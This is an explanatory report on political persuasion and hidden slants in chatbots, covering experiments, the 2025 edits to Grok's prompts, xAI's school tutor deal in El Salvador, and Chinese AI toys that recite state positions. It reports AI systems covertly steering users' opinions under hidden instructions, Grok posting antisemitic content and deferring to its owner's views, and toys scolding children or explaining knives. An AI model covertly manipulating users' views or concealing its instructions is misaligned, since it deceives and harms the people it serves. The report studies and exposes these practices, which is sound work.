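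Commercial models will argue for either political side when instructed to. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers had versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok argue for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, or against a higher minimum wage. Democrats tend to favour the first position and Republicans the second.

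### Arguing for a candidate

People may be more attached to a candidate than to a view on facial recognition. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and randomly assigned participants to a candidate's chatbot. According to an online summary of the paper, the conversations lasted three to five rounds, and another experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics.

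Lin and colleagues report larger effects on candidate preference than researchers typically find for video adverts. Potential voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. So the chatbots did more than strengthen existing support.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Steering can therefore work even when it is disclosed. But these people had agreed to hear a case for a candidate as part of a study, unlike a boy who opens a companion app to talk about football. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, the models also spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

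Research from 2026 suggests that these results may understate what newer models can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people better than expert humans do in written conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured what people did, using petitions, as well as what they thought, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

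### Slants that users don't know about

A chatbot can also favour one side while appearing only to help. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with a writing assistant in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions from GPT-3 for continuing their text, like those in some email programs. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media for some participants and criticise it for others.

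In early trials, GPT-3's suggestions tended to echo the writer's opinion instead of following the hidden instruction when the writer argued strongly for the other side. The researchers therefore inserted another instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, and repeated this throughout the text. Even then, the model supported the intended side in 86% of the full sentences it suggested but in only 62% of those that the participant had begun. Newer models probably need less repetition because they follow instructions better.

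After the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by an average of 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, both small effects. Even people who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, so laziness doesn't fully explain its influence on what people wrote.

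Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% thought so, but more than half still considered the suggestions balanced. These groups are approximate because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their initial views only afterwards.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested a chatbot. They had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative, or no slant. In one task, participants played a mayor who divides money among four public services. They drew up a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The changes were largest when the chatbot leaned against the participant's party:

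| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | -5.7% | -2.7% | +3.0% | +5.5% |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0% | +3.4% | -6.6% | -1.8% |

These figures are average changes from people's first budgets, and the last may not reflect a real change. They are large for a conversation of about five messages, but the budgets were imaginary, so people lost nothing by changing them.

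In the other task, participants learnt about obscure political topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American wildlife law. On topics that liberals tend to support, including this one, the conservative chatbot made participants from both parties less favourable towards the policy than the neutral one did, and by almost the same amount. It roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in each party. The conservative chatbot acted much like the invented companion that always leans one point in the same direction.

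The liberal chatbot did not add to support for these topics, apparently because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. GPT-3.5's default answers may have had a slant of their own. Or people may simply like a wildlife law more once they know what it does.

This task resembles a child's situation more than the other experiments do. About four in five participants began by asking what the topic was, and the results were the same among participants who had known nothing about it. A child who asks a companion about a war or an old law is in a similar position, but an adult has other political opinions to compare the answer with.

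The slanted chatbots did not use noticeably different persuasion techniques from the neutral one, but in the budget task they emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one talked more about fairness and the most vulnerable residents. This kind of slant is hard to spot in a single reply because each sentence may be reasonable.

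Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased. This is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, since Fisher and colleagues counted two of the four possible answers as yes. People who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't, but the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

### Comparing open argument with a quiet slant

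Nobody seems to have compared a chatbot that argues openly for a position with one that promotes the same position covertly. The table therefore compares separate experiments.

| | Open argument | Quiet slant | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | 9.4 points out of 100 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | About 0.2 standard deviations (Jakesch and colleagues) | Each effect measured, the comparison inferred |
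| Awareness | Participants knew (Lin and colleagues) | 10% or 30% noticed (Jakesch and colleagues), 54% (Fisher and colleagues) | Measured for the quiet slants |
| Continued use | Conversations as long as harmless ones (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No data on return visits | Length measured, return visits inferred |

The effects look more similar than they are because they were measured differently. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a shift of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, whereas in the writing experiment the share of people who gave a certain answer rose from 35% to 45%. If opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is a guess, then 9.4 points is about a third of a standard deviation. Open argument would then have a somewhat stronger effect than the writing assistant's slant. But Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and longer conversations,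 so the difference may have little to do with openness.

Being told about a chatbot's slant seems to help people resist it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded participants less when they had been told it had a political bias. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warnings gave some protection. The researchers randomly chose who would see a warning before the chatbot tried to change their minds, and in one study they also told some people the chatbot's specific motives.

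Fisher and colleagues found no such benefit among people who recognised the bias by themselves. This may be because people become suspicious only after an argument has influenced them. The researchers also did not choose at random who would notice, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. A seller that hides a slant has no reason to warn users about it, so warnings would have to come from parents, teachers or regulators, who would first have to discover the slant themselves.

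Whether people would keep using a slanted chatbot is the least certain of the three points. People mostly stayed in conversations with chatbots that argued against them, even though agreeable chatbots are generally more popular than challenging ones. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants the same fee if they stopped after two turns, yet the persuasive conversations lasted seven on average. In the first round of the experiments, people sent an average of 6.9 messages to a persuasive chatbot and 6.8 to one that talked about pets, phones or other harmless topics.

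The instructions also affected how long people kept talking. In one strategy, deep canvassing, the chatbot draws out the user's views before it argues. When the chatbot had no information about the participant, people sent 7.9 messages to the deep canvassing version, 6.8 to the one that relied on facts and 6.4 to the one that imitated a parliamentary debate. Yet deep canvassing was less persuasive than simply telling the chatbot to persuade. Perhaps people wrote more only because the chatbot asked them more questions. Still, a companion that draws out its users' views and steers them a little might keep them longer than one that recites facts, even if each conversation has less effect.

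Conversation length is a poor substitute for return visits, as Chai's tests showed, and these conversations were limited to ten turns. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that people would hold long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey. People may also object more to persuasion when they picture it in their own lives. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or a chatbot trying to change their opinion. Participants judged outreach more harshly if it was openly persuasive, and also if it came from AI.

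A seller would probably lose fewer users with a subtle slant than with open argument, because most people in the writing experiment didn't notice the slant. Even among participants whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But participants it contradicted accepted fewer of its suggestions than those who agreed with it, which may be an early sign of annoyance. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants how useful the assistant was, but not whether they would want to use it again. The experiment on perceived bias included a question about using AI again to challenge one's ideas, but this question concerned AI in general, not loyalty to a particular chatbot.

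### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested a slanted chatbot on minors or given a slant to a companion that people already knew. In the experiments on quiet slants, participants averaged 38 and 39 years old and used a writing tool or an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes.

The *Science* experiments on quarrels can't fill this gap because they tested a warm tone, not a long relationship. A child might trust her AI companion more than she would a stranger and accept its account of a border dispute without thinking. She might also find it odd that the companion has started talking about borders, and stop using it.

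Researchers could test this with adults first. They could recruit people from both sides of a question and randomly give them either a companion that remembers them or a plain assistant. Half the chatbots of each kind would have the same hidden slant. After a month, the researchers would compare opinions:

effect of the relationship = (companion with slant − companion without) − (assistant with slant − assistant without)

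If the slant shifted companion users' views by 8 points and assistant users' views by 5, the relationship would account for the extra 3 points. The experiment could also record how many people in each group noticed the slant and how many were still using their chatbot.

A version for minors would need parents' consent and a topic where a change of mind would do no harm, such as whether schools should start later in the morning. Fisher and colleagues took similar care with adults, choosing fairly neutral topics, telling participants about the slant afterwards and letting them withdraw their data, though nobody did.

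## Grok: an owner's edits and a national school contract

The political answers of Grok, a commercial chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed several times in 2025 because someone at the company edited its instructions. People can use Grok as an app or mention it in a post on X, Musk's social network, to get a public reply. In December 2025, xAI agreed with the government of El Salvador to bring Grok to over a million pupils. The edits show how much control an owner has over a chatbot's answers, but nobody seems to have measured whether they changed users' opinions. The experiments with slanted chatbots are still the best guide to how such answers affect people.

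### White genocide and baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's account on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide*. Whatever users asked, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to kill white people there. It did so even when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

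xAI explained the incident the following night. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly blocked results accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed that change through without approval.

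If these accounts are true, one employee could change what Grok told everyone on X, at least for a few hours; otherwise, someone senior wanted the edits. Outsiders can't tell which, and xAI didn't name the person in its statement. According to IT-Online, the company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.

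### The July change and its withdrawal

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025) could quote this instruction in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts. xAI also newly told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. According to Fortune (2025), Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

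Late on 7 July, xAI also updated some code that feeds into Grok's account on X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

In an apology quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*, xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that an outdated instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts. Musk also said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

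On this account, xAI had accidentally made Grok echo extremists. That is probably only part of the explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting from users. The company had also just told Grok it could be politically incorrect. One set of edits can evidently make a chatbot both more slanted and more likely to copy the people it talks to.

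The withdrawal was also incomplete. xAI had just removed Grok 3's permission to make politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, but the prompt for Grok 4, a new model released that same week, allowed them again. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, though it did not do so when asked for the best type of mango. Its prompt contained no instruction to search for his opinions, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The programmer Simon Willison thought the most likely reason was that the model "knew" xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI.

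xAI then revised the prompt again. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the company dropped the permission and told Grok not to rely on the views of Musk or xAI. The revised prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and added: "No need to repeat this to the user". Anyone could read this instruction on GitHub, but a person who only chatted with Grok would probably never learn of it.

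### Forty-one questions

The New York Times made the most useful independent measurement. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions written by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and reports that some changes directly followed Musk's complaints.

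By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions (at least 21) had moved to the right, particularly those about the government or the economy. But answers to about a third (about 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A single left-right score would have hidden much of this change. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", but on some social questions his company's edits apparently had the opposite effect to what he wanted.

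Some edits were much narrower. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* mentions one that made Grok present declining fertility as the greatest threat to civilisation, a view Musk often expresses. It also reports that later changes brought Grok's answers closer to neutral. Grok still differed from its rivals in Burn-Murdoch's 2026 test, where it nudged simulated users towards the centre-right.

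The Times' reporters used Grok through its programming interface, so they may have missed effects that appear only on X, where the chatbot reads the posts around a question. The results are still decent evidence that prompt changes can shift a real product's answers on many topics without producing anything as obvious as MechaHitler.

### What a prompt can do without retraining

An operator can change a system prompt overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learnt in training. To retrain a model, a company needs computing time, a new round of tests, and either examples of the answers it wants or a reward model.

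However, models follow prompts loosely. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. An instruction about South Africa can therefore turn up in an answer about baseball, and permission to be politically incorrect can lead a model to repeat the worst of the unfiltered web text it was trained on. A prompt can supply a few facts and a point of view, but not knowledge of a whole subject. Its influence can also weaken when the user argues strongly for the other side, as it did with the GPT-3 writing assistant.

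Retraining can build a slant into a model's default answers, so that it persists whatever the prompt contains. It can also have unintended effects, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o showed. Unlike an edit to a published prompt, retraining leaves no text for journalists to find on GitHub. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a mild example of a tendency that readers of the prompt could not have predicted, though probably nobody at xAI chose it. xAI dealt with it by adding a line to the prompt, so operators can sometimes use a prompt to suppress what a model has learnt.

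Publishing prompts is a useful but partial safeguard. xAI attributed the worst of the July trouble to code outside the model that affected how Grok handled other people's posts. Readers of a published prompt also have to trust that the company uses the same text in its product.

### How long each change took to notice

| Change in 2025 | What gave it away | Time until outsiders noticed |
|---|---|---|
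| "White genocide" instruction, 14 May | Replies to unrelated questions | Hours |
| "Politically incorrect" instruction, early July | Users' complaints and the published prompt | Days |
| Code update, 7 July | Antisemitic posts | Less than a day |
| Gradual shift to the right, from May | The Times' test with old prompts | Measured in September |

People noticed the crudest changes to Grok fastest. The changes were also easier to spot because Grok replies in public on X, where thousands of people can see the same strange answer and compare it with others. A companion talks to one child in private, and if it began discussing South Africa during a chat about football, the child might tell a parent or might just find it funny.

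A slant confined to a few topics would be much harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot is slanted only when it discusses a border dispute, which comes up in one conversation in 500. An inspector who read 200 conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none about the dispute. Even if she found one, the answer wouldn't look out of place, because the child had asked about the border. To recognize the slant, she would have to know the subject well or compare the answer with those of other chatbots. A test like the Times' would also miss the slant unless one of its 41 questions was about that border.

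The known incidents are thus a poor guide to how often companies slant their chatbots. In those cases, somebody was clumsy, and a careful operator might slant a chatbot without drawing any complaints. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence against hidden slants, though this doesn't mean that they are common.

### The agreement with El Salvador

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) and El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, announced that they would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools over two years. xAI says it aims to give every child, urban or rural, tutoring that follows the curriculum and adjusts to the pupil's pace, preferences and level. Bukele presents the project as a way for El Salvador to leap ahead of other countries through bold policy. Teachers are to remain in charge of their classes, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor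 gratuito con IA* (2026).

xAI also sells companion characters, so the same company now runs companions and a state's school tutor. There is no public evidence that the two share instructions, and a maths tutor is not a companion. But the commercial pressures on them differ. A companion that argues with its users may lose them, while a pupil can't easily drop a tutor that her school has chosen. In the school market, the company has to please the government.

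The public documents are fairly clear about who sets the curriculum but give little detail on nearly everything else. Dinero's *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo* reports that the tutor will follow the national curriculum, which gives the government a say over content. xAI and the government will jointly create datasets, teaching methods and rules for governance, auditing and safety. The same announcement says Grok prioritises objectivity and truthfulness, which is hard to reconcile with its record in 2025.

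xAI's announcement leaves out who writes the tutor's system prompt, who can change it and whether the public will be able to read it. On data, Infobae reports a promise of regular audits and controls to protect pupils' information, but the announcement doesn't specify who may read their conversations. The price is also undisclosed, according to Exame's *Bukele troca Bitcoin por IA e cria política extrema* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Economist.

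Exame also reports that the presidential palace runs the project directly and that education ministry officials have little access to the pilot schools. However, Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology* names the ministry as officially responsible for carrying out a wider school reform, financed by a World Bank loan. It is unclear how much of that money, if any, will go to xAI.

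Critics mainly fear that the project will give the government and technology companies access to children's personal data. They have some reason to worry about Bukele, who, according to Exame, has filled the constitutional court with allies and ended presidential term limits. His government also makes openly value-laden decisions about schools, including new rules on discipline and courtesy and a ban on inclusive language, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025). The government or xAI could easily write such rules into a tutor's prompt, but nobody has published evidence that either has done so.

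Governments have long chosen what state schools teach, and an AI tutor that follows the curriculum is like a textbook in that respect. But parents can read a textbook, and every pupil gets the same one. A tutor's answers vary with the question and the child, and someone could change them overnight.

### What schools were using by late 2026

On 5 September 2026, Bukele wrote that a pilot with AI tutors had run in 171 public schools for a little over a year and had since expanded to more than 1,000, according to Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026). He also wrote that it would reach every public school within 18 months. In October, Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación* put the number of schools with digital tutors at about a thousand. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas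 para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the reform aims to reach about 500,000 pupils, half the number in xAI's announcement.

It is hard to tell how many of these pupils use Grok. Exame describes it as the tutor for maths, science and reading in all 171 pilot schools, but El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs. The reform began with ten schools in 2024, and by Bukele's account the larger pilot started around the middle of 2025, months before the agreement with xAI. The thousand schools said to have AI tutors may therefore not all use Grok.

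In a June 2026 test, pupils in the pilot had results comparable to the German and Swedish averages in the 2022 round of PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. These results are weak evidence of Grok's effect. The test covered 1,198 pupils, about seven per school, and the government had chosen schools with good connections, prepared teachers and a willingness to take part, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026). The schools also received teacher training and new materials, and Bukele has said that the AI tutors don't deserve all the credit.

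The test didn't cover pupils' opinions either. Political values have few chances to come up in maths and science and more in reading passages, but history or civics would be a much better test. A parent with access to a pupil's account could ask the tutor about Bukele's mass arrests, which have put almost 2% of the population in prison, and then ask the public version of Grok the same question. If the answers differed, the next step would be to find out who wrote the tutor's instructions.

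## Chinese AI toys that recite official positions

Testers have asked two Chinese AI toys political questions. Talking Tom's AI companion is a toy cat for the Chinese market, and Miiloo is a plush toy that the Chinese company Miriat has sold on Amazon. Each gave the Chinese government's position on some subjects and rebuked testers for remarks about Xi Jinping, China's leader. They are probably the clearest examples of companions for young children that contradict the user on politics, although no study shows that either one changed a child's views.

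### Talking Tom's test records

The company Talking Tom, whose app games are popular with Chinese children, released its toy in late 2024. The toy cat wakes when a child says its name and answers questions in Chinese and English. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, received records of the toy's tests from Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter.

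The manufacturer's testers had asked the toy hundreds of questions, apparently since the end of 2024. Most were things any child might ask, such as how to spell "elephant", but others were about Mao Zedong Thought, Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre.

Testers told the toy that Xi is autocratic on different dates and with different test versions of the model. When one of them added that he was self-serving, the toy called the statement "completely wrong". It said that the people deeply love Xi, listed his achievements and suggested that they "talk about something happier". The wording came from official texts. For example, the phrase about Xi putting people at the centre of his work has appeared in the Party's newspaper since at least 2021.

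Talking Tom contradicted its user in the first sentence of its reply. A companion trained only on users' approval would be unlikely to do this. Replika rejected only two of the 126 harmful beliefs that the invented incel told it.

The toy sometimes stayed silent instead of arguing. It gave no response when a tester said "Beijing Tiananmen incident". When the prompt was "Taiwan independence" (which China Media Project translates as "Taiwanese separatists"), the model generated an answer but the toy never spoke it.

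### Between the model and the loudspeaker

These differences suggest that the toy's political behaviour comes from several layers, which different companies may control. Some of this is established in the records, and the rest is inference.

| Possible layer | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Language model filed with the regulator | Talking Tom has worked with the AI company West Lake Xinchen since 2024. West Lake appears to have filed its main model in December 2023. | The toy uses that model or one based on it. |
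| Keyword review | Questions about the war in Ukraine and the disputed Diaoyu Islands failed, with a code for "not reviewed". | Sensitive words triggered the code. |
| Withheld speech | The model answered the prompt about Taiwan, but the toy stayed silent. | A check blocked the answer before the toy could say it. |
| Testing of the finished toy | Testers put the same political statement to several versions. | The company adjusted the model when it disliked an answer. |

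The first layer could explain the lecture about Xi without any effort by the toymaker. A model has to protect "core socialist values" to pass the regulator's review, so a company that buys a filed model probably gets the official answers with it. Colville writes in *China Chatbot 27* that a state standards institute has also helped produce sample test questions matching the 31 risks in the official safety standard. Talking Tom's testers may have worked from a list like that, but the records don't show where their questions came from.

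The evidence for the middle layers is weaker. A tester apparently tried the Tiananmen prompt only once, in passing, so the toy may have misheard or lost its connection. A fault in the speech software could also explain why the toy didn't speak its answer about Taiwan. Repeating each prompt twenty times, mixed with harmless ones, would show fairly quickly whether a filter or a fault was responsible.

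What a child would notice depends on whether the model or a filter is responsible. If the model contradicts her, she hears the view the toy promotes and can tell that it conflicts with her own, but if a filter silences the toy, she may just think it has stopped working. She would also find it harder to change a filter's response than a model's, since the filter will block a word however often she repeats it.

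The records also don't show how the toy behaved once it was on sale. Testers used several versions, and they may have seen the lecture about Xi as either a success or a failure that needed fixing.

### Miiloo on Taiwan and Winnie the Pooh

In December 2025, NBC News tested Miiloo, an AI toy that chats and tells stories in a high-pitched child's voice. It was one of the top inexpensive results for "AI toy for kids" on Amazon, according to the NBC report quoted by Santa Clara University. When testers asked whether Taiwan was a country, the toy spoke more quietly, called the island "an inalienable part of China" and presented this as beyond dispute, according to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*.

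The testers also mentioned the comparison between Xi and Winnie the Pooh, which China censors. Miiloo called it "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful" and said such "malicious remarks are unacceptable", according to Futurism's *Bow to Your Leader*.

NBC reported that Miiloo "repeatedly" gave its answer on Taiwan but only "at times" indicated that it was programmed to reflect the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The answer on Taiwan is the better evidence, because chatbots often make up explanations of how they work. Miiloo's description of its own programming doesn't establish that anyone at Miriat wrote such an instruction. NBC's wording also doesn't show how often the toy gave either response. To measure that, testers would have to ask the question many times in different wordings and publish the count.

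Miriat had little commercial reason to want these answers, since an American parent who overheard them might well return the toy. More likely, the company bought a model made to satisfy Chinese regulators and sold it abroad without changing its default answers. If so, a toymaker can pass on a government's position without intending to or even knowing it.

The same toy gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife. Someone in the supply chain had evidently taken more care to protect Xi's dignity than to keep young children safe. This suggests that the political answers came from the underlying model, not from safeguards Miriat designed for children.

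Talking Tom corrected an opinion, while the question to Miiloo about Taiwan contained no opinion, so Miiloo only gave its default answer. A real child who asks why a president looks like a cartoon bear is probably not making a political point, but she would get the same scolding as an adult who was making one.

### Other toys in 2026

In late 2026 NBC and the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, tested more toys. The published accounts mostly concern sex, weapons and bad spelling, and include no new answers about Taiwan or Xi, so it is unclear whether Miiloo was typical of Chinese toys sold abroad.

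Contixo's AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat for children aged three and up, had nearly the opposite problem. It gave detailed answers about the Rohingya genocide and the Katyn massacre, according to Kurir's *Roditelji kupili detetu plišanu mačku*. It also gave a graphic but historically accurate description of Mussolini's execution, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. Several large retailers removed their listings for the toy after NBC published its results, although the toy was not reciting an official position.

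Other toys avoid such subjects. Kaspersky's *Knives, kinks, and shooters* describes tests in which researchers set the child's age to five and asked about dangerous objects, sex, drugs, religion and politics. Curio's plush rocket Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's chatbot, usually said it didn't know or suggested talking to an adult. Some toys tested by the Atlanta station WSB-TV also referred children to a trusted adult, though they still engaged with risky topics. So a toymaker that doesn't want its product to discuss Taiwan can have it refer the child to a parent. Talking Tom also changed the subject, but only after stating the Party's view.

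KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that two of the seven toys PIRG tested treated the user as a child at first but later stopped, one after about 20 minutes and the other after 30 to 40. Political corrections might also stop partway through a conversation if they depend on instructions given at the start, but they would probably last if they came from the model's training or a separate filter. Testers could check this by asking about Taiwan at the beginning of a conversation and again half an hour later.

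### Correction by topic

Talking Tom and Miiloo both seem to follow the child's lead until a particular subject comes up, and then give a fixed reply. This topic-triggered correction is a form of value steering, because a child who admires Xi and a child who dislikes him would both hear the same praise. (That is an assumption for the admirer, since the published examples are all critical or neutral.)

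This is a much weaker form of steering than the experiments with persuasive chatbots tested. Those chatbots argued for up to ten turns, and the most effective ones used many facts. Talking Tom spent a few sentences on Xi and then changed the subject. A company trying to convince children would be unlikely to drop the subject so soon. The replies seem designed to avoid trouble with the regulator, and any effect on children's opinions may be incidental.

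Some Party theorists want AI to do more than this. Colville reports that Zhang Wenjun of Beijing's Party School has argued that generative AI can tailor Party ideas to each person's preferences and deliver them when that person is most receptive, which for students means evenings and weekends. Zhang was writing about the general public, not toys, but a companion that brought up Party ideas unprompted and tailored them to the child would be much closer to the persuasive chatbots than to Talking Tom.

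Even a short correction might have some influence. A child who sees the toy as a friend could stop criticizing Xi to avoid upsetting it, without changing her mind. Or she could find the sudden lecture funny and provoke it again. AI toys also give strange replies that have nothing to do with politics. In a Cambridge study that The Week describes, a five-year-old told a toy called Gabbo "I love you", and it answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines. A child used to such replies may pay little attention when a toy corrects her about Taiwan.

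Researchers could test the effect using a harmless topic. They might give two groups of children the same toy, but program one group's toys to firmly correct any child who prefers dogs to cats and then change the subject. After a few weeks, they could ask the children which animal they prefer and whether they would tell the toy their answer.

### Where a child has no view

For a young child, the toy's default answer probably matters more than the correction. A companion can echo only a view it can detect, and general assistants reliably tailored their political answers only when they could infer the user's politics. A four-year-old who asks whether Taiwan is a country has no position for the toy to infer, so any answer she hears comes from the toy's makers or its training data.

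The toy tells all the other children who have no view much the same thing. If they believe it, their views all shift in the same direction, and a before-and-after test would show steering even though the toy never argued with anyone.

In the invented example where each exchange moves a user a tenth of the way towards what the companion says, a child who starts at 0 and hears +3 twice moves only to 0.57. A real child might forget what she heard the same day. But she might also move more than a tenth of the way each time, because she has no opinion of her own to weigh against the answer.

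An agreeable toy could then preserve the view that its default answer introduced. If the girl later repeats that Taiwan belongs to China, that is now her view, and the toy will confirm it. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the answer an undecided user became sure of depended on which opinion she happened to voice first, and a default answer could supply that opinion.

The seller also risks less with a child who has no view on the subject than with an adult who believes the opposite and may get annoyed and leave. The child's parents might object if they heard the conversation, but American parents would be more likely to complain than Chinese parents, most of whom would recognise the answer from their own schooldays.

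It is not known whether children believe what toys tell them about politics. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of children and AI toys, cites earlier research on why children may trust AI-generated content too much, and describes a relationship in which AI feels "both authoritative and emotionally safe". Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) found that all three toys it tested had design features that create emotional attachment. This evidence makes it more plausible that children would accept a toy's default answer, but none of it concerns political answers.

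### How often children ask

The adults who tested these toys deliberately raised subjects like Xi Jinping, which small children probably don't talk about. When children in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) set rules for AI toys, they most often wanted the toys to be civil (41 of 71), for instance by not saying bad words, and many wanted them not to hurt anyone (27 of 71). Their rules were about how to treat people and hardly mentioned politics. Children also may not use the toys for long. Caixin Global (2026) reports that early tests of Chinese AI toys found heavy use at first and then a rapid decline as the novelty wore off.

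This objection is probably mostly right about Taiwan and Xi. A toy that its owner stops using after three weeks is unlikely to have shaped their opinion of either. Even the alarm about Pixie-Paw's gory answers came from journalists who had deliberately asked about atrocities.

But children can raise these subjects without meaning to discuss politics. A child may ask about a flag at a sports event or a war on the evening news, and an older one may ask about history homework. Questions about the war in Ukraine were among those that failed in Talking Tom's tests. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* warns that growing reliance on chatbots for information creates conditions for more state control over that information. A child who asks a toy instead of looking in a book is an early example of this reliance.

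Default answers also cover far more than border disputes. Children ask what makes somebody a hero, or whether they must obey an unfair teacher, and a toy has to answer. Children often already have firm views on manners, as their rules for toys suggest, so an agreeable toy can echo them. Defaults probably matter most for questions that children ask often but haven't yet settled. We can't learn much about those questions from Talking Tom's records or the Miiloo tests.

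In China, a toy's separate influence on children's views would be hard to detect, even about Taiwan, because children hear the same answer at school and on television. The toy may matter there mainly because it doesn't offer a different answer.

Toy companies could find out how often such questions come up. According to Kurir, Wired reported in January 2026 that a security flaw at Bondu, an American toymaker, had exposed more than 50,000 records of children's conversations with its toys. Nobody should use leaked transcripts of children for research, but a company that stores its toys' conversations with children could count how many mention a country, a war or a leader, and publish only the totals.

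## China's 2026 rules on companion services

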